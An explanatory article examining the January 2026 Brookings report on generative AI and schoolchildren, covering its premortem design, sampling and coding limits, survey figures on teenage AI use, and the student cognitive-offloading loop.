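# The Brookings report of January 2026 on the risks and benefits of generative AI for schoolchildren

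## What the Brookings report is and what it concluded

*A New Direction for Students in an AI World: Prosper, Prepare, Protect* is a report of roughly 200 pages on how generative artificial intelligence (AI) may affect schoolchildren's learning and development. Mary Burns, Rebecca Winthrop, Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim wrote it for the Center for Universal Education, which works on schooling worldwide and is part of the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington. Brookings launched the report on 14 January 2026. It was the final product of a task force on AI in education that the center set up in September 2024, with members from governments, international bodies, teachers' organisations, business and networks of students and families.

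The study was a premortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why, so they can prevent it. Brookings asked what risks generative AI poses to children's education, and what people can do now to prevent them while keeping the benefits. Its researchers read more than 400 studies and consulted about 500 people in 50 countries. The report is for governments, technology companies, school systems, families and nearly everyone else involved in schooling. Brookings urges each of them to take up at least one of its twelve recommendations over the next three years.

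### The verdict and its conditions

The report's central finding is that the risks of generative AI in children's education "overshadow its benefits". Burns and colleagues attached several conditions to that finding that are easy to leave out of a headline.

The phrase "at this point in its trajectory" ties the finding to the way companies were releasing AI, and children were adopting it, when the authors did their research in 2025. The finding is a judgement about where this was leading, which different products or habits could change. It applies to generative AI, not educational software in general, and to children under 18, not university students. It also covers more than classroom use, because the authors counted what children do with AI at home, unsupervised. A member of the project's steering committee explained why: "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are."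 Brookings describes the damage so far as "daunting" but "fixable", and *AI's future for students is in our hands*, a Brookings commentary published with the report, calls the risks "neither inevitable nor immutable".

Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says*, a story from the US broadcaster NPR, covers most of this in the text, but its headline shifts the meaning slightly. "In schools" leaves out children's use of AI at home and on their phones. "Outweigh" suggests that the authors quantified the risks and benefits, but they base their verdict largely on a difference in kind, because in their view the risks damage foundations that children need before they can enjoy the benefits at all.

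Burns and colleagues do not call for a ban on AI in schools, and reading the report that way is a more serious mistake. Tech Brew's *AI can't be your tutor* (2026), published the day after the launch, discussed the study together with the prospect of state bans modeled on school phone bans. But in a brief on the recommendations, Brookings asks teachers to develop methods that are "AI-aware, AI-assisted, and, when necessary, AI-resistant", and lists drafting, generating ideas and revising as tasks in which AI can support a learner. Another recommendation is to find money to close the gap between those who have AI and those who do not, which would be hard to reconcile with a ban.

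The confusion is understandable. In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles adopted year-long moratoriums on student use of AI, and Brookings' *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026), a commentary drawing on the task force's findings, defended the slowdown. Even that commentary argues for pausing or limiting what students use directly while keeping applications that demonstrably help, such as assistive technology and translation for multilingual pupils.

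### Generative AI, and narrow and wide use

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or code in answer to a request. Schools had used other kinds of AI for years. Winthrop (2026), in *How to Rein in the Bad of AI*, gives the example of Prodigy Math, a video game in which a child advances by solving maths problems. Its content is programmed in advance to lead the child to the right answer. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, instead runs on a large language model, which uses patterns learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Winthrop notes that such a model will almost certainly complete "I would like coffee with" using "cream" or "sugar", not "blueberries". Because ChatGPT composes text instead of retrieving it, it can attempt nearly any homework task, and it can also invent historical figures and events.

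ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, a conversational AI built for the general public, not for children or teaching. An AI companion is a chatbot that people design or use as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. *AI Chatbots* (2026), written by researchers for JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, defines the two separately but concludes that the difference matters little for policy. It gives two reasons: people also use general-purpose chatbots for company, and the risks come from the underlying technology and design.

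Much of the worry about schoolwork is about cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself. People do this routinely when they use a calculator or, in the Digital Wellness Lab's example, set a reminder on a phone. The worry is that children may hand over a task before they have learned to do it. Rebecca Winthrop has since argued, in an interview for Center for Humane Technology's *AI Is Breaking Education. Rebecca Winthrop Has the Blueprint to Fix It*, that "cognitive stunting" is the better term for this, because a child who never practised a skill has nothing to offload.

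The report divides uses of AI into narrow and wide, terms that Winthrop takes from Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. Narrow use serves a specific teaching purpose, with vetted content and usually under a teacher's direction. Winthrop gave Education Week the example of a pupil who reads a paragraph in an interactive textbook several times, still does not follow it, and asks the textbook's AI to explain it another way (Vilcarino, 2026, *The Risks and Rewards of AI in School*). Wide use is direct, unstructured use of general-purpose chatbots or AI companions not designed for children or learning. In the standard example, a student types a couple of sentences into a chatbot, has it write a whole essay and hands that in. Some students told the researchers that they also ran the result through a "humanizer", a program that disguises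 machine-written text, and that their teachers did not catch them.

Burns and colleagues find that the benefits "appear to accrue" from narrow use and the risks from wide use. This distinction is useful, but it conflates the type of product with how a child uses it. A teacher who has a class critique an answer from ChatGPT is using a general-purpose product for a narrow purpose. A pupil can also rely too heavily on a tool that experts designed carefully, and Brookings acknowledged in the September commentary that thoughtfully designed narrow systems can have unintended consequences.

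### Six benefits and six risks

The authors group their findings under twelve headings. The rows below do not pair a benefit with its opposite.

| Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|
| **Access:** fills gaps where teachers or materials are short | **Cognitive development:** offloading, and weaker knowledge, reading, writing and critical thinking |
| **Time savings:** frees teachers from routine work | **Social and emotional development:** artificial intimacy, manipulation, loneliness |
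| **Learning outcomes:** helps with reading and writing, above all in a second language | **Trust:** strains relations between teachers and students, and among peers |
| **Personalisation:** fits the work to each student's needs | **Safety:** loss of privacy, sexualised content, bias, surveillance |
| **Accessibility:** supports neurodivergent students and students with disabilities | **Dependence:** erodes autonomy and agency |
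| **Assessment:** marks work and shows what to practise next | **Inequality:** widens divides of income, place, language and accuracy |

The two lists are the same length, but this doesn't mean that the risks and benefits are equal. Some entries overlap. For example, a student who cannot begin an assignment without a chatbot shows dependence and probably harm to cognitive development too. Other entries affect children only indirectly. Saving a teacher time helps a child only if the teacher spends that time on the child, a condition the authors state. Fairness appears on both lists, since AI can bring lessons to children who had none and can also give richer schools the more accurate tools.

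### AI-enriched and AI-diminished learning

Burns and colleagues apply the instructional core, a model that Winthrop and Emiliana Vegas set out in 2020, to judge whether a given use of AI helps or harms. The core is the interaction of learners, educators and content, and the authors place parents alongside it. They ask whether the use changes who takes part in the core, what those people can do, and how much they interact with one another.

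Learning is AI-enriched when AI expands participation, capability and the connections among students, teachers and content. A child in a remote area gets lessons that were previously unavailable, or a dyslexic child becomes able to read the materials. A teacher with less paperwork can fit lessons to individual students, and a textbook that answers questions helps students engage more closely with the content. Learning is AI-diminished when AI has the opposite effect. Students disengage, their critical thinking weakens because software does their work, or suspicion about whether AI wrote something damages the relationship between teachers and students.

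Brookings' Chinese-language summary, *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026), gives the fullest official definitions of the enriched and diminished outcomes. It adds that the enriched outcome is more likely with accurate tools that have safeguards and are made to support children's learning, and the diminished one with tools for the general public that have few safeguards and may give wrong information.

The instructional core model gives no rule for weighing AI's effects when some are good and others bad. Winthrop describes teachers who let students get AI feedback on an essay before handing it in, which the teachers would never have had time to provide themselves. This seems to increase the students' capabilities, but students take it as a sign that the teacher does not care, and the relationship suffers. Whether that classroom is enriched or diminished depends on how much each effect matters.

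The definitions are also close to tautological. Brookings describes enriched learning as the product of well-designed tools within a sound approach to teaching, and diminished learning as the product of overreliance. Few people would expect good design to harm learning or overreliance to improve it. The verdict's substantive claim is that children are currently getting more diminished learning than enriched learning. That claim depends heavily on how many children use AI, how often, and for what.

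### How many children use AI

Generative AI use is common among young people in the national surveys that Burns and colleagues compiled. In South Korea, 95% of those aged 13 to 19 had used ChatGPT in 2024, as had 58% of those aged 9 to 17 in Argentina. In Singapore, 80% of those aged 13 to 17 used generative AI at least weekly that year. In 2025, 94% of Australians aged 14 to 17 had used a generative AI tool, as had 67% of those aged 13 to 18 in the United Kingdom. The figures come from different questions put to different age groups, so they cannot be used to rank the countries.

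According to a table in the Brookings report, 91% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used generative AI in their personal lives in 2025. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages in September and October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). Pew's sample represents all American teenagers who live with their parents, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Chatbots are only one form of generative AI, which may explain part of the gap, and differences in sampling may explain more.

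McClain and colleagues found that 54% of teenagers had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, reported in *New Research* (2025) that the share of high school students using generative AI for schoolwork rose from 79% to 84% in early 2025. RAND, an American research organisation, found that use for homework among students from middle school to college rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to MeriTalk SLG's *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules*. The level of use is therefore uncertain by about 30 percentage points, but both surveys that measured change found an increase.

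Heavy use is less common. One in ten of the teenagers Pew surveyed said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Another 21% said some and 23% a little, while 45% had not used one for schoolwork at all. Twelve per cent had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The newest international figures are similar, and come from PISA 2025, the test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, published in September 2026, shows that AI use for schoolwork is widespread in most countries, but only about one student in five reports using it almost daily.

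None of these surveys separates narrow from wide use, and all rely on what students are willing to admit. Winthrop says many students keep quiet about using AI because their schools forbid it. Parents are a poor check on these answers, since about half of those Pew surveyed said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

Winthrop points out that worldwide use of ChatGPT fell dramatically in the summer months of 2025, when schools and universities were closed. The drop would be hard to explain if most people used it for office work or entertainment, and traffic figures don't depend on people being honest about how they use it. But the figures don't show how much of the traffic came from children and how much from university students, or whether they had been using ChatGPT to learn or to copy.

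### Testimony, trials and correlations

The claims about how AI affects these children rest on very unequal kinds of evidence. One kind is testimony, which is what people report about their own experience in interviews or questionnaires. One student told the Brookings researchers, "It's easy. You don't need to (use) your brain." This is good evidence that some students use AI to avoid thinking, and of why it appeals to them. Testimony can also reveal harms that nobody had thought to measure. However, it cannot show how common a harm is unless the people asked are a fair sample, and it is weak evidence about causes because people cannot observe how they would have turned out without AI.

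A randomised trial tests cause and effect directly. Suppose researchers randomly assign half of 600 pupils to practise maths with a chatbot and the other half to do ordinary exercises, then give everyone the same exam. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in ability, motivation and home background, apart from chance differences whose likely size statisticians can calculate. If the gap in exam marks is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the researchers can attribute it to the chatbot.

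Trials give narrow answers, each about one tool and one group of pupils over a few weeks or months. They are poorly suited to studying the gravest risks Brookings lists, because those risks concern development over years and researchers could not ethically assign children at random to grow up with an AI companion. The authors acknowledge in their summary that rigorous long-term studies of AI's effects on students are still scarce.

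A correlational study compares people who already differ in what they do. The OECD (2026) reports that in PISA 2025, students who said they used AI to draft text for writing assignments scored lower than those who said they did not. Drafting with AI may have held them back, but it is just as possible that students who were already struggling turned to AI for help, or that something else, such as a chaotic school, caused both the AI use and the lower scores.

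Researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, typically family income and education. In another PISA result, frequent users who had learned at school to assess the quality of AI-generated information scored slightly higher in science. But better-off students reported such lessons more often, so the higher scores could reflect their background rather than the lessons.

Studies of either sort often express their results as an effect size, so that readers can compare findings from different tests. The usual version takes the difference between the average scores of two groups and divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

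effect size = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

If pupils with a chatbot average 64 marks, pupils without one average 60, and the standard deviation is 20, the effect size is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. A one-mark difference on a short quiz with a standard deviation of 5 also gives 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to above about 58% of it, and an effect of 0.5 to above about 69%.

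An effect size measures how large a gap is but not its cause, so a correlational study can yield a large effect size that has nothing to do with AI. It also depends on what the test measured. Only an exam taken without the chatbot can show what pupils have learned. If the pupils in a trial can still use it during the final exam, the effect size measures how well they perform with help.

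## How the study was carried out and what its design can show

Brookings researchers asked people what they had seen and what they feared, questioned a panel of specialists, and read what others had published. They ran no trial and gave pupils no tests. The report's verdict is the researchers' judgement of this material, so its strength depends on whom they asked, what they asked and how they combined the answers.

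### From launch to publication

The task force began work in September 2024, during the United Nations General Assembly meetings in New York. In October, Brookings' *The world needs a 'premortem' on generative AI* (2024) announced a two-year project and invited readers to email their views. The premortem exercises started in December. Interviews, focus groups and consultations ran from January to September 2025, the Delphi panel worked from June to August, and the steering committee commented on a draft in September. Brookings published the report in January 2026, sixteen months after the task force began work.

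Brookings gives slightly different dates on its project page, with interviews continuing into October and drafting running from then until December. It also dates the start of the in-depth analysis to June, when the team still had months of interviews ahead. This overlap is normal in interview research. Researchers can test early findings in later interviews, but their early conclusions can also shape the questions they ask.

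The two research questions that Brookings announced in October 2024 already concerned risk, and they are nearly the same as those in the final report. Neither set includes the question of whether the risks exceed the benefits, although that comparison became the headline finding.

Winthrop explained how the team arrived at the comparison in a 2026 webinar, AI for Education's *Best Practices for Building AI Awareness in Young Learners*. The team had asked whether children's use of AI was on the right track, and found the answer "super duper confusing". There were many benefits and many risks, and the "sense making" took a long time. The team therefore reached its verdict by deliberating over what it had gathered, not by calculation.

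### The premortem

Brookings' *Imagining failure to attain success* gives the opening premise of a premortem as "It's (2035). Our innovation, product, or project has failed. Why?" Participants suggest causes, discuss how each might have come about, and sort them into categories. They then work back to the present, pick out the most serious risks, and decide what to do about them now. For example, a group thinking about AI in schools might suggest that pupils stopped writing their own first drafts, trace this to homework that a chatbot could complete, and conclude that teachers should start moving some writing into the classroom.

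The method comes from research on decision-making, and the psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington had published an experiment which found that people give longer explanations of an event when they take it as certain than when they think it only possible. Brookings uses the researchers' term for this, "prospective hindsight". The finding is about how much people can think of, and longer explanations are not necessarily more accurate.

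Brookings claims two main advantages for assuming failure at the start. It reduces overconfidence, which tends to be worst in groups whose members share goals and experiences, and it makes criticism easier to voice. A teacher with doubts about a new tool may keep quiet in a room full of enthusiasts, but if the organiser asks everyone to assume that the tool has failed, the teacher's task is to find fault with it. According to Brookings, educators especially need this push because they tend to see new technology as progress.

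These are good reasons to use a premortem to list things to guard against, but problems arise when someone compares that list with a list of benefits to judge which outweighs the other. Brookings notes with approval that participants can't easily dismiss a concern by saying "that could never happen", because the group has already assumed the failure. But sometimes that objection is correct, and the exercise has no step where a participant can use it to rule a concern out. The exercise also doesn't assign probabilities. A far-fetched cause and a likely one can both end up on the list, and the group ranks them by discussion.

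Brookings's published timeline shows no opposite exercise to balance this one, in which people would imagine that AI had greatly improved schooling by 2035 and explain how. The study did gather benefits in other ways, including interviews in which teachers, parents and students described many of them. But it made a special effort to imagine harm without a matching effort to imagine success, so its list of risks could well be longer or more vivid than its list of benefits even if the actual risks and benefits were equally large.

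Past experience is another source of bias. Brookings warns that people use it to fill gaps in their understanding and "tend to assume that tomorrow's problems will resemble yesterday's". The task force had social media in mind. Winthrop told the webinar that "we've seen this movie before", referring to how social media spread without much influence from people who understood child development. Mishra (2026), a member of the task force, admits in *An AI Premortem* that he wrote about how to use social media in classrooms without considering polarisation or young people's mental health.

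That regret is a good reason to ask about harms early. It may also have drawn attention to harms familiar from social media, such as loneliness and compulsive use, and away from new ones. AI may still cause the familiar harms, but a premortem cannot establish whether it does.

### Interviews, focus groups and consultations

In its slides, Brookings gives the number of people who took part through each method.

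| Method | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Students, parents and educators | 226 |
| Focus groups | Experts | 71 |
| Consultations | Stakeholders | 232 |
| Delphi panel | Education leaders and AI specialists | 21 |
| Sum of the four | | 550 |
| Total that Brookings states | | 505 |

The counts for the separate methods add up to 550, which is 45 more than the stated total of 505. The total may count individuals, some of whom took part in more than one way, such as in a focus group and later on the Delphi panel. However, the label on the slide is "505 participations", and the Chinese-language summary from Brookings describes 505 respondents to the interviews, focus groups and consultations alone, whose counts add up to 529.

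The gap is too small to affect any conclusion. ProFuturo's *Learning in the Age of Cognitive Delegation* makes a more serious error when it treats all of these people as interviewees, describing "more than 500 interviews and focus groups". The largest group in the table is consultations, a term that covers anything from a long conversation to a comment on a proposal.

An interviewer can ask one person to explain a remark or give an example. A focus group brings out disagreements and reminds members of things they had forgotten, but their answers are not independent. If the first speaker mentions privacy, the next five may well do the same, so eight people agreeing in one room is weaker evidence than eight people raising the same point separately.

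A chart in the slides shows how many people from each group informed its account of the risks: 117 teachers, 72 experts, 68 students and 41 parents. The teachers, students and parents total 226, the number of interviewees, and the 72 experts are one more than the number of focus group participants. The chart's 298 people therefore appear to come from the interviews and focus groups, not from the consultations or the Delphi panel.

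Teachers made up just over half of the interviewees, and the 68 students made up 30%, or about 13% of the stated total of 505. Most of the testimony about how AI affects children therefore came from adults. Adults can notice things that a child cannot, such as a change in a class's writing over several years, but they are poorly placed to report what children do with a phone at night.

Neither the slides nor the summary explains how Brookings found its interviewees. This matters because people who agree to talk about AI in education are likely to have stronger feelings about it, or more experience of it, than those who do not. The open invitation of October 2024 would have attracted such people, and so would the networks of the task force's members, which included teachers' organisations and groups of students and families.

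A separate Brookings survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India illustrates the problem. Only 3% said they did not use AI, according to *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools* (fitzyhistory, 2026), a teacher's detailed reading of the report. The survey had more respondents than any of the four groups in the table, so it seems to be additional to them. The result surprised fitzyhistory, who had been arguing that teachers lag behind their students, and who was wary of generalising from a small sample in two countries. Selection is a bigger concern than sample size, because if teachers who use AI were more willing to answer a questionnaire about it, a larger sample would have had the same bias.

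### The Delphi panel

Brookings also consulted 21 education leaders and AI specialists through a Delphi panel. AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study Part I Bending the Arc of AI in Education* describes the technique as gathering anonymous expert opinions over several surveys and using the results to form a consensus. For example, the organisers might ask each panellist to rate, from 1 to 10, how badly AI companions could harm children, and the first ratings might run from 3 to 9. The organisers would then send everyone an anonymous summary of the ratings and the reasons for them, and ask for a second rating. A panellist who gave a 3 might move to 5 after reading an argument she hadn't considered, or she might keep her rating and explain why. After a few rounds, the organisers would report how far the panel agrees and where it remains divided.

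Anonymity is the main advantage over a meeting. Nobody has to contradict a minister or a famous professor in public, and people can change their minds without embarrassment. The repeated rounds also make panellists respond to one another's reasons, which they couldn't do in a single questionnaire.

Agreement among the panellists shows only what they think. If all 21 rely on the same few studies, or if the organisers chose people who already shared a concern, the rounds will produce a firm consensus without adding any evidence. Some people also move towards the group's middle position simply because they can see it. The Brookings slides give the panel's size and dates, but not the questions, the number of rounds or the final level of agreement. Readers of the slides cannot tell whether the panel endorsed the verdict by a wide margin, or whether the organisers asked it about the verdict at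 all.

### The literature and the three premises

The review of more than 400 articles and studies is the part of the project that could supply evidence about cause and about how common a problem is. The number of documents does not show how much of this evidence there was, because 400 publications on AI in education can include opinion polls, policy papers and essays as well as trials, and many may concern adults or university students.

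Brookings describes its work as a "close review" and does not present it as a systematic review, which researchers often use to draw a conclusion from a body of studies. In a systematic review, researchers write down in advance which studies they will accept, search for all of them, grade each one for quality and give the better ones more weight.

Winthrop's webinar talk illustrates the mix of evidence. She cited a comparison of high school students' college application essays from before and after ChatGPT, a poll of American teenagers about talking to AI friends, and a test in which ChatGPT gave more sophisticated feedback on the same essay if told that the student liked classical music instead of rap. All three are relevant to children's education, but they support very different claims, because the first compares two periods, the second records opinions, and the third measures a chatbot's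 behaviour with no child involved.

Burns and colleagues read this literature with three premises in mind, which Brookings sets out in its summary. The first is that children's cognitive, social and emotional development depend on one another. Children need language and self-control to get along with others, their ability to manage emotions affects their attention and persistence, and relationships give them a reason to learn. The team therefore looked at AI companions and life outside school as well as lessons.

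The second premise is that schools serve several purposes. They teach academic subjects, they are where children learn to cooperate, settle disagreements and live in a diverse society, and they look after children while parents work. The authors therefore judged AI by its effect on all these purposes.

The third premise is that adopting technology does not in itself improve education. Brookings considers the results of decades of investment mixed at best. It cites a 2024 working paper by Ronak Jain and Samuel Stemper, who studied 2.5 million 15-year-olds in 82 countries and found that the arrival of 3G mobile internet significantly lowered scores in maths, reading and science and weakened pupils' social ties and sense of belonging. Brookings argues that technology helps most as part of a carefully designed and well-executed strategy.

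Each premise is defensible, and most people who work in schools would probably accept all three, but they still affect the result. The third places the burden of proof on those who want to introduce AI, partly on the basis of evidence about mobile internet, which differs from AI in many ways. The first two widen what counts as a harm. They make an AI maths tutor that raises marks but leaves pupils talking less to their teacher a doubtful case, although it would be a clear success on a narrower view of schooling.

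The study's wide view should in principle have lengthened the lists of both benefits and risks, but it mostly lengthened the list of risks. Social and emotional development and trust each have a heading among the risks, while none of the six benefit headings is social or emotional. Yet the report contains at least one possible example of such a benefit. In Afghanistan, where the Taliban have barred girls from secondary school, chatbots have become "emotional lifelines" as well as tutors for some isolated young women, according to fitzyhistory. The report treats the Afghan programme as an example of access.

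### What the percentages count

Readers will be most tempted to take statistics from the study's chart of risks. By fitzyhistory's reading, harm to thinking accounts for 65% of the students' figure, 46% of the parents', 44% of the teachers' and 18% of the experts'; safety accounts for 27% of the experts' figure, 6% of the teachers' and 3% of the parents'. fitzyhistory takes the students' percentage to mean that 65% of them named harm to thinking as the primary risk.

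The percentages more likely describe shares of the concerns each group raised than shares of the people in it. One parent out of 41 is 2.4% and two are 4.9%, so no whole number of parents rounds to 3%. Among the 72 experts, 19 are 26.4% and 20 are 27.8%, so no whole number rounds to 27%. If the percentages do describe concerns, talkative participants counted for more than quiet ones. About two-thirds of the concerns that students raised would then be about thinking, and the share of students who had that concern could be higher or lower than 65%.

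The counts of concerns also depend on coding, in which researchers assign each passage of what people said to a category. The categories overlap. In the slides, Brookings files a teacher's complaint that "we are not using our brains to think" under dependence, although it fits cognitive development equally well. A parent's fear that their son might come to trust an AI platform more than a parent appears under social and emotional development, but could just as easily have gone under trust. Another team could reasonably code the same interviews differently and produce a noticeably different chart. Researchers usually guard against this by having two people code the same passages separately and reporting how often they agree, but the slides include no such figure.

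Even if the bars did count people, a bar of 7% would represent only about five of the 68 students. If Brookings had drawn those 68 at random from one country's schoolchildren, the true figure for that country could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The 65% figure would have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way. But the students came from more than one country. Spread evenly over the study's 50 countries, they would number fewer than two per country, and five students cannot represent the children of all 50.

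The reported split of 56% harms to 44% benefits does not measure how large the harms and benefits are, whether it counts people or remarks. If it counts remarks, one about a chatbot saving ten minutes would count as much as one about a child withdrawing from friends. The split is also close to equal, though the study's questions began with risks. It therefore gives little support to the verdict that risks overshadow benefits, which has to rest on the report's argument that the risks are more fundamental.

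The differences between groups are more informative than the percentages. Experts mentioned safety far more than parents or teachers did, and students were the most concerned about thinking. Sampling problems would not easily produce such wide gaps by chance, but part of the difference may come from the format, since the experts spoke in focus groups and the others mostly in interviews. A study's ranking of AI's risks evidently depends a good deal on who takes part.

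### Evidence of different quality

Brookings' design is well suited to showing that something happens, since one clear case is enough. Winthrop told the webinar about high school students who, after their school banned ChatGPT, photographed their homework and sent it to Snapchat's built-in AI or to Meta's. If a survey had asked those students whether they used ChatGPT, the ban would have looked successful. An interviewer who let them talk learned that they had switched to other apps, and now knows to ask about those apps in the next survey.

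Interviews can also suggest how a cause might lead to an effect. Some students told the researchers that they could no longer see why they were in school when the technology could do everything they did there. This suggests that AI may reduce effort by making the work seem pointless, as well as by making it easy to avoid. The two explanations call for different remedies, and a trial that only compared exam marks would not distinguish them.

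The same interviews cannot show how many children feel this way, or whether AI is responsible. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, soon after the pandemic's long school closures and when most teenagers in richer countries already had smartphones. A teacher who has watched pupils' writing decline since then cannot tell how much of the decline is due to AI, the closures or smartphones. Interviewing more teachers from more countries would not solve this, because they all lived through the same years.

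Readers of the report need to know which of its claims come from interviews and which from stronger evidence. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, found that the report does not systematically weigh its evidence. William Penuel is a professor of learning sciences at the University of Colorado Boulder who previously directed evaluation research at a centre for technology in learning for 13 years. The National Education Policy Center, based at the same university, commissions outside experts to review reports from policy research organisations. *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (National Education Policy Center, 2026), which announced the review, praises the report's breadth of perspectives and research but adds that the report does not weigh evidence "by quality or type", leaving readers to draw different conclusions. Penuel also thought the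 recommendations gave decision makers too little guidance.

The criticism of the evidence is fair. A school leader who trusts testimony could finish the report convinced that AI is already damaging pupils' minds, while another who accepts only trials could conclude that hardly anyone knows yet whether it is. The report could have prevented much of this disagreement by stating the kind of evidence behind each finding.

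Brookings relied heavily on what people told its researchers. It explains in its summary that it concentrated on the lived experience of children and the adults around them because the field was so young and because it first needed to establish how people were using AI. Waiting for long-term trials would also have defeated the purpose of a premortem. These reasons justify the choice of method, but the method alone can't support a finding as definite as that the risks "overshadow" the benefits.

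Brookings was modest about the project from the beginning, writing that the premortem would "by no means be the definitive statement". Its slides repeat that the goal was to start a conversation. Penuel criticizes the authors partly for being too modest. In the summary that the National Education Policy Center published, he faults their reluctance to assess decisively whether future benefits can outweigh the current risks.

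## Interviews: students handing their thinking to AI

The most common worry in the Brookings study was that students were letting AI think for them. Burns and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in a passage that Winthrop quotes in Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026). They present the loop as "what study participants view as a straightforward progression", a more careful claim than most news coverage conveyed.

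A student gives part of a task to a chatbot, finishes sooner and gets a mark as good as before or better, so the student hands over more of the next task. According to the Brookings report, this increases dependence, then offloading, then "cognitive decline", which leads back to more dependence. A student who hands over more work also gets less practice at doing it alone, a step the report leaves implicit.

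Maya, an invented 14-year-old pupil, has to write a history essay every month. In September she writes it alone in five hours and gets 60 out of 100. In October she asks a chatbot for an outline, spends three hours on the essay and gets 66. By December she pastes the question into the chatbot, changes some words in the answer, hands it in after 40 minutes and gets 72. Her parents and her teacher think she is improving.

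In the second term, the teacher has students write an essay by hand in class. Maya doesn't know how to start, because for months she has taken her arguments and their order from the chatbot. She gets 58. Classmates who also started at about 60 but wrote all their own essays now average 68. Maya decides she is bad at essays and gives the next one to the chatbot without trying it first.

This can happen even if Maya isn't lazy, because at each step she does what earns her good marks. The loop also depends on how she is graded. If her grade had been based on essays written in class, she would have discovered the problem in October.

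Some evidence from outside the interviews supports the claim that students practise less. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports that high school students' average time on maths word problems, which they can paste into a chatbot, fell 31% between ChatGPT's launch and late 2025. It found that their time on graphing problems, which are harder to paste, stayed about the same.

### Working for marks

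Burns and colleagues argue that many of the harms to learning come largely from adding a powerful technology to school structures that have barely changed since the late nineteenth century. In their recommendations, they call the underlying problem "transactional task completion", in which pupils do a task, hand it in, collect a mark and move on. One secondary school student described the routine as "memorize, recite, forget".

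A chatbot is very good at what this kind of schooling rewards. Roytburg (2026), in *‘Students can’t reason’*, compares students to the rational consumers of economics, who want the best grade for the least time, and notes that even high achievers feel pressure to use a tool that demonstrably raises their marks. A teacher quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI’s risks in education* wondered, if students can get credit for work they didn't do themselves, "what purpose do they have to actually learn?" Ethan Hutt and Jack Schneider, who study grading, made a similar point on WBUR (2025), distinguishing the exchange value of education (what a credential will get you) from its use value (what the knowledge lets you do). Maya's chatbot essays have exchange value but very little use value.

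The Brookings report also attributes this to human nature. In a passage that fitzyhistory quotes, it says that people have evolved to offload mental work, so students "naturally take shortcuts when given the opportunity". Anna Vignoles, an education economist who directs the Leverhulme Trust, made the same point in the World Economic Forum's *3 messages to young people from leaders at Davos* (2026), saying that all species like to conserve energy and that learning takes effort.

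These two explanations lead to different expectations about reform. If dull, mark-driven tasks are the main cause, students should offload much less when the work interests them. According to AVID Open Access, the report does predict that motivation will separate students who think deeply from those who take shortcuts. If saving effort is the main cause, students will give even a fascinating assignment to the chatbot when it is due the next morning. The interviews include examples of both but don't show which matters more.

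### Reading, writing and knowledge

One teacher told the researchers, "Students can't reason. They can't think. They can't solve problems." Most of the testimony is more specific and useful than this.

One expert said that teenagers who used to say they disliked reading now say "I can't read, it's too long". The report raises concerns about cognitive patience, its term for the ability to keep one's attention on complex ideas. A pupil who has a chatbot summarise every chapter learns roughly what the chapters say but gets no practice at following a long argument.

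The Brookings report's concern about writing is partly that students' essays will become too similar. According to Roytburg, the report cites research in which each additional human essay added two to eight times as many new ideas to the collection as each additional ChatGPT essay. This shows that a teacher would see fewer new ideas if the whole class handed in ChatGPT's essays. It doesn't show that the pupils have become less creative, which would require comparing essays they wrote without ChatGPT.

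Content knowledge and critical thinking are closely linked because, as Winthrop puts it, "you can't think critically about nothing". She told NPR that children who get answers from a chatbot never engage with the material, so they don't learn to tell truth from fiction or recognise a good argument.

The same interviews also include much praise for AI. Teachers said it can "spark creativity", get students past writer's block and help them organise a draft, as long as it supports their effort rather than replacing it. In the Brookings slides, a parent, a student and a teacher all say that "AI explains things better". Interviewees therefore disagreed about how AI affects writing and understanding, or at least described different uses of it.

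Teachers and students outside the study have made similar complaints. Prof G Media's *What AI Is Doing to School* describes a survey of nearly 200 American educators, half of them at universities. They thought AI had done the most damage to writing, critical thinking and creativity, and less to maths. The educators chose to respond to a request for stories about AI, so they probably felt more strongly than most. A commentary published by the National Education Policy Center quotes students who were uneasy about their own habits, including one who said of AI that "it has taken creativity away from me".

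### Passenger mode, digital amnesia and dependence

Passenger mode is a term from Winthrop's earlier research with the journalist Jenny Anderson on why teenagers lose interest in school. Passengers attend, behave and may get decent marks, but they do the minimum and have "effectively dropped out of learning". The opposite is explorer mode, in which students take the initiative and learn because they want to. About half of the middle and high school students in that research reported school experiences that encourage coasting, and fewer than 4% said they were regularly in explorer mode.

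Passengers existed before AI, and the Brookings slides mention only "expanding" passenger mode. AI could expand it because a chatbot removes even the small amount of work that passengers used to do. A passenger in 2015 who copied from a study guide still had to find the right page and reword it, and might have learned something along the way.

Teachers also described students who could not recall what was in assignments they had handed in. The report calls this "digitally induced amnesia", a slightly misleading name because amnesia is the loss of a memory and these students never formed one. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (2025) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people who wrote essays with AI also had trouble recalling them moments later.

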